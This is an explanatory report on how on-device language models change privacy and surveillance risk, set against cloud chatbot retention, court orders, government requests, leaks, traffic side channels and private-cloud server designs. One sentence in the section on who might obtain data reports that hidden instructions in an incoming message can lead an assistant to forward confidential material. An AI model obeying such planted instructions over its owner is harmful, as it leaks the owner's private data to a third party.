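# Do language models on personal devices reduce or increase surveillance and data-privacy risk?

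## What changes when a language model runs on the device

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use these models to summarise documents, answer questions and operate other software. Most of this work happens in data centres, where a company's servers compute the reply to what someone types into a chatbot. Running a trained model is called inference, and running it on these servers is called cloud inference. Smaller models can now run on phones and personal computers, which is called on-device inference. *As We May Search* (2026) lists Google's Gemini Nano, which summarises text inside the Chrome browser, and the models behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. When a model runs on the device, the text does not have to go to a server.

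The effect on privacy depends on much more than where the model runs. Following a single request is the easiest way to see why.

### One request, followed twice

Suppose a phone owner asks an assistant to "summarise my messages from the clinic". The request doesn't contain the messages, so a search component must first go through the message store and rank what looks relevant. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechSonar 2025 Report* (2024) compares this technique to a library assistant who fetches documents for the model. The search may well fetch more than the owner had in mind, such as a test result, a bill, or a message from a sister asking about the result. Software then assembles the prompt, which is everything the model receives for one answer. The prompt includes the owner's request, the retrieved messages, standing instructions from the developer, and perhaps the owner's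 name and the date.

When a phone app uses a cloud model to summarize text, the phone encrypts the prompt before sending it, and the provider's servers decrypt it because the model needs readable text. Encryption therefore protects the prompt from eavesdroppers on the network but not from the provider. The servers generate the summary and send it back to the phone. The provider may keep both the prompt and the summary, and courts can sometimes order it to produce those records. The app then reports that someone used the summary feature, how long it took, and whether it crashed, often without the user noticing.

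When the model runs on the phone, the software still gathers the messages and builds the prompt in the same way. It can search the same store under the same permissions and pick up the same message from the sister. But the phone now does the computing that turns the prompt into a summary, so no server needs to receive the clinic messages for this step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that prompts "never leave the device". This is true of the computing step, but it doesn't describe the whole path the data takes.

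Running a model on the device moves data storage there but does not necessarily reduce how much is stored, and designs differ widely. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano for apps, keeps no record of a request or its result. The app that made the request can still save the result. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) traced prompts through popular programs for running models on personal computers. They recovered readable copies from memory after the model had answered, and found others that the programs had written to disk. They conclude that keeping inference local "removes one source of exposure" but does not control what the surrounding software does next.

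When a language model runs on the device, its answer no longer has to cross a network unless the assistant uses it to do something online. *OpenJarvis* (2026) describes a personal assistant that keeps inference, memory and usage data on the owner's machine, but its tools can still reach outside services that the owner has opted into. Many systems also automatically send a request to a server when the local model cannot handle it.

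Usage reports can also continue. On Android, Google restricts this channel by giving AICore no direct internet access and routing its traffic, including model downloads, through a separate open-source component. But *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), which describes the protected area of Android where such features run, still mentions performance and stability metrics that should not identify anyone.

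Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local inference determines where the computing happens, but not who assembles the data, what is kept or when a request goes elsewhere. Both work at Google, and they examined public documentation for four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft. They could not determine, for any of the four, how well the system governs and discloses its use of tools and its routing of requests to remote servers. They did not test the products, so this finding concerns only what the companies have published.

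### Why small models now fit

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a device normally has to hold all of them in working memory to compute an answer. The space they take is simple to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each model parameter in 16 bits. A model with 3 billion parameters then needs 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes, or 6 GB. That is most of the memory in many phones, which also have to run other software. At 2 bits per parameter, the same model needs 0.75 GB. Apple (2025) used 2 bits per parameter for its phone model, which has roughly 3 billion parameters. Rounding parameters this coarsely would normally make a model perform worse, so Apple included the rounding in training to let the model learn to compensate.

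Laptops can hold larger models. Google estimates that its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model needs 26.7 GB of memory at 16 bits and 6.7 GB at 4 bits, including some overhead. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the parameters and run them without Google seeing how. Longer prompts take extra memory beyond these figures, so summarising three years of clinic messages needs more memory than summarising last week's. *A Survey* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways to shrink a model. Pruning deletes the parameters that matter least, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.

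Apple's 2026 models include a 3-billion-parameter model for its devices and a 20-billion-parameter one for the most capable of them. Even at 4 bits, 20 billion parameters would take up 10 GB of memory, so the device keeps the full model in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request. Older hardware can run smaller models. *Less Is More* (2026) reports a 2.6-billion-parameter model producing 30 tokens a second on the ordinary processor of a Pixel 7 Pro, a phone from 2022.

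In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call purely local inference "often infeasible" on consumer processors. That applies more to large models and long prompts than to a short summary, but it explains why some requests still go to servers. Apple sends complex reasoning and multi-step tool use to larger models on servers, under a design that it says hides the data even from Apple.

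### Privacy, surveillance and the setting

This debate often conflates two risks. Data-privacy risk is the chance that information reaches people who should not have it. Surveillance is systematic watching by a party with power over the person. The sociologist Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines it as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influence, management or protection. Lyon distinguishes it from spying because it need not be secret. It can also serve benign purposes, as when health authorities track disease. A thief who copies the clinic messages once breaches the owner's privacy but does not surveil anyone. An employer who openly records every worker's screen is surveilling all of them, even if the recordings never leak. A change in technology could easily lower one risk and raise the other.

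Identifying the "people who should not have it" requires a standard. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. By this standard, patients can tell doctors intimate things without any loss of privacy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) divides each flow into five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, for example). Changing one part can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a clinic follows the norms of health care when it sends a test result to the patient, but not when it sends the same result to the patient's manager.

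Under the theory, an assistant can violate privacy even if it runs locally. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) considers an assistant with a long memory, whose user shares medical facts to get health advice. Those facts later become available in a professional setting. This can happen on a phone with no network connection. If the assistant drafts a note to the user's manager and mentions the clinic appointment, the information has moved between settings even before the user sends the note.

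A further difficulty is derived data, which is whatever software produces from personal data, such as summaries, search indexes, labels and guesses. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original facts are enough to govern what someone infers from them. Often they will not be, since a list of appointment times may reveal little until software infers a diagnosis from it. The theory is weakest where norms have yet to form, and there is no long-standing custom about what a phone may infer and remember about its owner.

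### Who might obtain the data

Every protection works against some parties and not others, and end-to-end encryption is a clear example. An ordinary messaging service can read the messages it passes on. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that under end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles each message and the receiver's device unscrambles it with a secret key that the service never holds. A hacker who breaks into the service, a curious employee, or a government that demands the messages from the company would get nothing readable. Outsiders should learn nothing about a message's content, not even whether it contains a particular word.

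However, the devices at each end hold the messages in readable form, and an assistant gathers them there. If the assistant uses ordinary cloud inference, text that encryption kept from the messaging company goes to an AI company. Knodel and colleagues therefore recommend processing on the user's device where possible. This keeps the text on the device but doesn't protect it from anyone who already has access to that device.

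For the clinic messages, the parties who matter are these:

| Party | Route to the messages | Effect of moving the model to the device |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Receives the prompt and may store it | Closes the route, unless fallback or a tool reopens it |
| Operating-system maker | Writes the software that gathers data, and sets its defaults and updates | Leaves the route open, and may give the maker's software more to gather |
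| Other apps | Use permissions the owner granted, or get data through the assistant | Little direct effect |
| Thieves and malware | Steal or infect the device, or break into the provider | Removes the provider as a target for these prompts; the device remains one |
| People with physical access, such as a partner or repairer | Open an unlocked phone | None, though stored summaries make searching quicker |
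| Employers or parents who administer the device | Set its policies and install software on it | None by itself |
| States | Order the provider to hand over records, seize the device, or require software on it | Removes the provider's copy; the other routes remain |

Chung and Badhe point out that the people who send messages can also be a privacy risk. A sender can hide instructions in a message, and an assistant that treats them as its owner's may forward something confidential, even if the model runs on the device.

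### The argument on each side

People who think on-device models reduce risk point first to the data that the provider no longer receives. A company that never receives a user's clinic messages cannot leak them, train on them or surrender them to a court, even if its policy changes. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) write in *LM-METER* that local models "eliminate this exposure", meaning the transmission of data across public networks and its processing in remote data centres. *Less Is More* calls the resulting guarantee "an architectural fact", in contrast to a policy promise. A single break-in at a provider can also expose millions of people, while a stolen phone mostly exposes one person's data.

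The opposing argument is that a local model makes it practical to search through everything on a person's device. Phones have held people's messages, photos and records of their movements for years, but this information was protected partly because nobody had time to read it all. A local model can read it with little human effort. It works on messages after decryption and can turn them into summaries and labels that are far easier to search than the originals. This ability is available to whoever controls the device, meaning whoever decides what software runs on it, what that software reads and where the results go. That may not be the person carrying it. Whoever is watching can also upload a few lines of summary instead of all the data, which reduces the risk that someone will notice the traffic.

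Both arguments apply to the system in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026). A single-board computer detects objects in a camera's picture, discards the picture, and has a local language model write an alert in ordinary language. Neither a cloud company nor the language model receives any footage, which improves privacy for anyone walking past. The person who installed the camera also gets written notes on what was in view without having to watch.

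The two sides are mostly talking about different parties, the provider in one argument and whoever controls the device in the other. Knowing that a model runs locally therefore does not decide between them. Four more specific questions get further, and they apply equally to a cloud chatbot and to a laptop that an employer manages:

1. What data does the software read? For the clinic request, this could be one conversation or the whole message store.
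2. What does it keep? Derived data counts here. Deleting the messages achieves little if a summary and a search index survive.
3. What leaves the device? Prompts are the obvious case, but fallback requests, tool calls, backups and usage reports can all carry data out.
4. Who can change the answers to the other three? A setting that the owner controls offers a different kind of protection from one that an administrator can switch remotely, or that the next software update can reset.

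## What cloud chatbots keep and who can obtain it

A cloud chatbot's provider decides how long to keep the prompts it receives. Its published policy covers only part of what can happen to a chat, since courts, police and intruders can all obtain records that a user would not expect from reading it.

### What the providers keep

Under OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms, the company kept a ChatGPT conversation on its servers until the user deleted it, then normally erased it within 30 days. OpenAI could train on these conversations unless the user opted out. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told consumers that it would keep their chats for up to five years if they allowed training and apply a 30-day retention period if they did not. Under Google's 2025 terms, its Gemini app deleted conversations automatically after 18 months by default. Human reviewers at Google read some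 conversations, and the company kept those for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals.

Advertising is a newer use of chatbot conversations. In December 2025 Meta began choosing advertisements based partly on what people tell its AI assistant, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI matches the advertisements to the subject of the conversation and says that advertisers do not see the chats.

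Providers also check chats automatically for abuse. Anthropic compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and runs a classifier to find new ones. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the same period. The companies sent these reports without waiting for a warrant.

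The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that users can hardly verify a company's promise not to train on their data, and that policies can change. A company may also not be allowed to keep its privacy promises, as happened with OpenAI in 2025.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other news organisations brought similar cases. Users' chats became evidence because the newspapers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

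In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. Wang asked instead whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say that it would. In an *Order* of May 13, 2025, Wang directed it to keep, from then on, all ChatGPT output data that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws might require it.

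OpenAI's lawyers objected on June 3, 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, that the order to keep deleted chats "threatens the privacy rights of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users". District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright. That may well be true of some users, but OpenAI could not tell which ones, so it also had to keep the deleted chats of people who had asked about a rash or a divorce.

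OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) left already saved chats in storage, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A ChatGPT conversation that someone in Ohio deleted in July 2025 could therefore still be on OpenAI's servers after the duty ended. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had listed, wherever the users were.

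The newspapers also wanted conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the plaintiffs asked the court in July 2025 for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting how the parties could use the evidence.

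The 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded customers of ChatGPT's business and education versions, and software developers who reach the models directly. The chats that went to the plaintiffs' lawyers therefore came from the users with the least bargaining power over their terms. A court filing by OpenAI (2025) shows that Wang ordered the company to give the same sample to a second group of plaintiffs, who were suing as a class.

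On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, bringing the total under the two orders to 108 million. The additional logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, quoted on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details from these logs too.

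It is hard to say how much removing identifying details protects people. Software can take out a name and a telephone number, but someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a quarrel with a sister may still be recognisable. Removing more would protect users better but leave less evidence. In a motion of July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) complained that OpenAI had redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they were "unusable".

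In the same motion they asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order, and had hidden its ability to search the rest. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from O'Brien and Noveck (2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). As of November 2, 2026, the court had not ruled on the main question, whether copyright law's "fair use" exception allows a company to train a model on news articles (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

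ChatGPT users could delete their chats, and OpenAI defended that ability in court. The judge in the case still ordered the company to keep deleted chats, even though the dispute was about newspaper articles and almost none of the users were parties to it. The judge could do this with a single order because OpenAI held everyone's chats.

### What governments ask for

OpenAI (2025) says it will disclose user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It divides government requests into those for content (what people wrote and what the model answered) and those for other data, such as names and email addresses. The numbers below come from its reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 and from its *Trust & transparency* page.

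| Period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content grew about elevenfold in a year and a half, but they are still rare for a company that reports over a billion weekly users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over content in response to 62 of the 75 requests, and these covered 84 accounts. A single copyright case involved 20 million conversations, so an ordinary American user was far more likely to have a chat copied for the newspapers' lawyers than for the police.

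Anthropic gets fewer demands. It reported none for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It also received 20 requests for account data and provided some in seven cases. Another seven requests were only to preserve data. American authorities can require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and deleting a chat once the records are preserved doesn't remove the saved copy. National security demands are harder to count because Anthropic reports them a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

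In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known American warrant for ChatGPT prompts, based on court records in Maine. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites told an undercover agent online that they used ChatGPT, and pasted in some harmless exchanges, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. The agents asked OpenAI to identify the account behind those prompts and hand over its other conversations and payment details. OpenAI supplied some data, although the agents had apparently already identified the suspect from other remarks.

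The agents in this case had the text and were trying to find out who wrote it. A company that stores all its users' prompts can search them for a sentence and identify the user. Police can't do this when the model runs on people's own phones, because they would first have to know whose phone to search.

### A provider's records and a seized phone

In the United States, the legal standard is similar whether investigators seek chats from a company or from a person's device. Investigators normally get a warrant for the content of chats held by a company, which requires showing a judge probable cause, while a subpoena can be enough for a name and an email address. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. Border searches are a significant exception, since the government claims the power to inspect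 devices there without a warrant.

In practice the two routes differ more. A provider can read its own records and export them in an afternoon. Police who seize a phone have to get past its lock, and American courts disagree about when police may force the owner to help unlock it. The owner also knows that the phone is gone, whereas a chatbot user may not learn for a long time that the police have read their chats. Anthropic says it notifies users about demands for their data, except when the law forbids it or in certain emergencies. But investigators who unlock a phone get much more than a chat history, including photographs, messages, location records and any summaries a local assistant has made of them.

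Investigators can also obtain cloud chatbot conversations from a user's own devices. In *United States v. Heppner*, FBI agents searched a fraud defendant's home and seized devices holding his exchanges with Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not cover them. Among his reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's terms allow it to pass data to the authorities. Only the first of these would apply to a model running on the defendant's own laptop.

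European Union law treats the two routes less alike. In the *Landeck* case, Austrian police seized a man's phone over a parcel containing 85 grams of cannabis and tried to unlock the phone without asking a court. The EU's Court of Justice held in October 2024 that a court or independent authority must approve access to a phone's data beforehand, except in urgent cases. It did not limit such searches to serious crime.

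The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state directly order a provider in another to hand over content, usually within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A judge has to issue or approve the order, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. *Landeck* did not impose a similar test of seriousness for phones. The regulation covers services for which storing users' data is a defining feature but does not mention chatbots, so there is some room to argue about whether it covers them. An earlier policy from OpenAI (2024) directed requests about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland to its Irish company, under Irish law.

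Private litigants can also request chat records from providers. OpenAI (2026) has a page for lawyers who want to subpoena it in a civil case, and says that where legally possible and appropriate, it will notify users before disclosing anything. The other side in a civil case can also ask a party directly for relevant files, including chats kept only on their own computer.

### Leaks of stored conversations

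In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It later found that the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

In a more serious case, researchers at the security company Wiz found in January 2025 that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, was open to the internet without a password. It contained over a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but anyone who had found it earlier could have copied the contents.

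Both failures happened on the provider's side, and the users could have done nothing to prevent them except to type less.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

An outsider can learn something about a chat without breaking into anything. Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each fragment of text (a token) as soon as the model produces it. Encryption conceals the words but barely changes their length:

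encrypted size = original size + a small constant

An internet provider, a government or whoever runs the café's wifi can therefore see packet sizes and pauses that depend on what the reply contains. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tested whether these can identify the topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for the test.

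The attack's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the attack flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, including ones from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. Scores were lower for Google's models, which send many tokens at a time, at 82% to 84%, and lower still for Amazon's.

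Someone who monitors a whole network cares most about false alarms, because nearly all the traffic is innocent. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations could be caught with no false alarms (100% precision).

That figure is less solid than it looks. For several of these models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% once the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations. A single false alarm in about 2,340 test questions would produce exactly this drop. It scales up to 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against half a correct detection:

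0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

The "100%" seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of a couple of thousand questions, which is too few to show what would happen with 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or urge caution about the projection. They also tested only one topic, under controlled conditions. But real attackers could collect more training data and watch whole conversations instead of single questions, which might improve their results.

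McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before any provider had fixed the problem. OpenAI and xAI responded in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined to act or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add filler of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. In a test on a model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, yet McDonald and Bar Or think it probably removes the practical risk for now. This is plausible because, when the topic is rare, a few extra false alarms are enough to outnumber the real detections. Sending tokens in batches also helps with most models. Adding dummy messages helps somewhat but requires two to three times the traffic.

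### What a local model removes, and the providers' reply

When a model on the device answers a prompt and nothing else sends that prompt off the device, the provider has no copy that a judge could order it to preserve or that could leak from an unprotected database. There is also no reply streamed over the network for an eavesdropper to measure.

Police searches and civil requests can still reach whatever a device has stored, so Olejnik's claim that "No third party can access" the user's data with local models is too strong.

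Providers can reasonably reply that most people are bad at looking after computers. A large provider employs specialists who install security updates and watch for intruders day and night, while a family laptop may go months without an update. Providers also offer deletion that normally works. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), users made 751,976 deletion requests in 2024, and the company completed 739,248 of them at least in part. Ibrahim and colleagues found that local programs can leave readable copies of prompts on the disk. A provider can also ban customers who build monitoring tools, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

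This reply works best for a lost or stolen laptop with an unencrypted disk, where the chats would clearly be safer stored elsewhere. It works less well for malware, because people who use a cloud chatbot still use it from the same neglected laptop. However well the provider secures its servers, an intruder who controls that laptop can often open the chat history through the browser, where the owner is already logged in. Good security also doesn't protect chats from a court order, which the provider has to obey. A provider can be sure of not handing over readable chats only if it doesn't have them, which is the idea behind servers built so that even their operator cannot read the requests.

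## Apple Intelligence and Gemini Nano on phones

Apple and Google both run servers of this kind for their phones. The models on the phones can do only some of what the companies advertise, so the phones send the rest of the work to data centres, and personal data can go with it. Google says it wants such servers to handle data including sound from the phone's surroundings, end-to-end encrypted messages and the contents of the screen.

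### Where a request goes

Whether an iPhone processes a request locally or on a server depends partly on the feature. Apple says a model on the phone prioritizes notifications, while Image Playground, which draws pictures from descriptions, sends the description to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected server system. The newest iPhones also use a local model for more accurate dictation.

In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that can find things in a person's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about the screen, and act inside apps. According to Apple (2026), the index it searches works entirely on the device. The requests themselves may still leave the phone. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, Siri AI may process a request on the phone or send it to Private Cloud Compute, where the server determines how best to respond,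 including whether the phone can handle the request itself. A server may therefore receive "summarise my messages from the clinic" before the phone has searched for anything, even if the phone then does the rest. The policy gives no figure for how often this happens.

People who leave Siri AI off avoid this step, because the older Siri never uses Private Cloud Compute and works on the phone whenever possible. Apple said in June that Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China.

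On Android, an app can send a request to Gemini Nano through AICore, which keeps it separate from other apps' requests and answers it on the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two Pixel features that use a protected server system of the same name. Magic Cue uses it to make more timely suggestions, and the Recorder app uses it to summarise transcripts in more languages. The Gemini app is a cloud chatbot under the retention terms described in the previous section. Google's models may therefore process a Pixel owner's data on the phone, on protected servers or on ordinary servers, under very different privacy terms.

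Neither Apple nor Google makes it easy to see where a request is processed, and owners have to look for the information themselves. Siri's settings show whether speech is processed on the phone. iPhone owners can also turn on the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report and export a file of the requests that went to Private Cloud Compute. On a Mac, the report can cover either the last 15 minutes or the last seven days. Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in a network log in the settings.

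9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* describes a pop-up that asks permission before certain drawing features in Apple's office apps send data to Google Cloud. Cult of Mac says this pop-up is unrelated to Siri AI. An iPhone may therefore ask before sending a request to draw a shape, while a Siri request about a clinic can go to a server based on a choice the owner made when enabling Siri AI.

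### What the phone reports back

Even when the phone processes a Siri request itself, Apple stores the request's category, whether it succeeded, details of the device and, if the owner has allowed Siri to use location, the phone's approximate location. Apple may keep this data for up to two years under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the owner's account. It may use the data to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition, but says it does not train its foundation models on user interactions.

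Siri may also send Apple information that helps it understand what people say. This includes the names of contacts and relationships such as "my dad", names attached to faces in photos, the titles of reminder lists, and the names of installed apps. Apple says it doesn't link this information to an account or use it for marketing. The information is still quite personal, since a list of apps can include a pregnancy tracker or a dating app.

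Apple keeps search queries by default. If the phone's owner reads the clinic's message and asks Siri about the drug it mentions, Apple may keep the drug's name unless the owner has turned off a setting called Help Apple Improve Search. An owner who opts in to improving Siri shares far more, including audio and the conversation history in the Siri app.

The protected servers send Apple and Google less data. With Private Cloud Compute, Apple may collect the approximate size of the request and answer, the feature used and the time taken, but nothing about the content. Google says that when it needs statistics from Private AI Compute, it combines individual records inside protected hardware and sees only anonymous totals.

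### Why requests leave the phone

The main reason is that small models are worse at hard tasks, such as the complex reasoning that Apple leaves to its servers. Apple's June 2026 tests don't compare the phone model with the server models directly, but they offer indirect evidence of how the gap has changed. Human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter phone model to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the older one on 23.3%. For Apple's main server model, they preferred the new version on 64.7% of prompts and the older one on 8.7%. If the two tests are comparable, the server model improved more, so its lead over the phone model probably grew.

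One way to limit the exposure is to sort prompts by sensitivity. A small program on the phone reads each prompt, keeps the sensitive ones for the local model and sends the others to a more capable model in an ordinary cloud. This protects people only as well as the program can tell the two apart. The expected number of mistakes in a year is:

private prompts sent to the cloud = prompts × share that are sensitive × share of those that the program misses

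Suppose someone enters a modest 30 prompts a day, a fifth of them sensitive, and a program catches 95% of the sensitive ones. It would still send about 110 sensitive prompts to the cloud each year (10,950 × 0.2 × 0.05). A more cautious program would send fewer, but it would also keep more harmless prompts on the phone, where they would get worse answers. If it wrongly kept a fifth of the harmless prompts there, about 1,750 a year would be affected. Users would notice the worse answers but not the leaks, so a company has an incentive to send prompts to the cloud when the program is unsure.

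The mistakes are also hard to avoid. A program can easily spot a diagnosis or a bank account number, but "Can I fly the week after?" is sensitive only because of what the person asked before. Chung and Badhe point out that mundane fragments can together reveal something private, and a program that judges prompts one at a time will miss this. They also warn against relying on the labels apps attach to their own data, which may be incomplete or chosen to suit the app. The prompts that most need a large model are also often the personal ones. Summarising a year of hospital letters is both difficult and private, so sorting by sensitivity would leave it to the weaker model.

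Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute are meant to avoid this choice by processing sensitive prompts on servers designed to be unable to reveal them.

### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Since a model on a server needs a readable prompt, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) sets out to control what the server can do with it. The request passes through these steps:

1. The phone assembles the prompt and names the model it wants. It leaves the owner's identity out of the information used for routing.
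2. The phone attaches a single-use token proving that the request comes from a legitimate device. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, which shares out the work, offers the phone a small set of servers. It does not know whose request it is, so it can't steer a particular person towards a server that someone has tampered with.
4. The phone checks each server's attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. It compares this with a public log of approved software and refuses any server that does not match.
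5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The relay and the load balancer cannot.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The token in the second step relies on a method called a blind signature, which lets Apple approve a token without seeing it. In simplified form, the phone picks a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends Apple *m* × *r*^*e*, where *e* is a public number. Apple signs this by raising it to a secret power *d*, chosen so that the *e* and the *d* cancel out for *r*. The phone then divides by *r*:

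(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* ÷ *r* = *m*^*d*

These calculations use modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The result is Apple's valid signature on *m*. When the phone later uses the token, Apple can check the signature but cannot tell which phone the token came from.

Several features support Apple's promise to keep no user data. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and staff cannot log in remotely, even during an outage. Each server also creates new encryption keys whenever it restarts, so anything accidentally written to disk becomes unreadable. The security company Trail of Bits thought the design far better than many others, but noted in *PCC* (2024) that the promise can hold only if Apple uses the system to answer requests and never to train models, since training necessarily retains some information from the data.

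The public log is the most unusual part. Nobody can remove an entry without detection, and Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry so that researchers can examine it. Apple also supplies tools for running a copy of the server software on a Mac and pays for reports of serious flaws. However, it allows itself up to 90 days after logging the software to publish it, so a phone could send data to a server running a harmful version for weeks before any outsider could study it. The log would preserve the evidence, which should discourage Apple from trying this, but it wouldn't recover data that had already been exposed.

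An independent observer also monitors part of the process Apple uses to prepare the servers, and Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) covers the provisioning system for the year to July 2025. These checks provide little evidence about what happens to a request once a server is running.

In 2026 Private Cloud Compute expanded beyond Apple's own data centers. Apple and Google announced in January that the next Apple models would be based on Gemini (Google, 2026), and Apple's most capable server model now runs in Google Cloud on Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software and that iPhones will trust only versions it has approved. Apple keeps a ledger of the Google hardware involved. For parts that could leak data if compromised, it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers,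 so corrupting one manufacturer should not be enough to expose data. Google Cloud says the underlying software is open source so that outsiders can check it.

Apple said in June that this version would gain its full protections gradually during the summer preview, so people who tried the most demanding features early may have had weaker protection than the published design describes.

### Google's Private AI Compute

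In November 2025, Google announced a system with much the same aim. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the system uses anonymous tokens and routes requests through a relay, run by third parties, that hides the phone's address. Google also says that administrators can't access the user's data and that the system deletes it when the session ends. The request passes through several servers that run in enclaves, areas of a processor that hardware isolates even from the machine's main operating system. A model then answers it on Google's own AI chips, which have comparable protections, and another server checks the answer against Google's policies before sending it to the phone.

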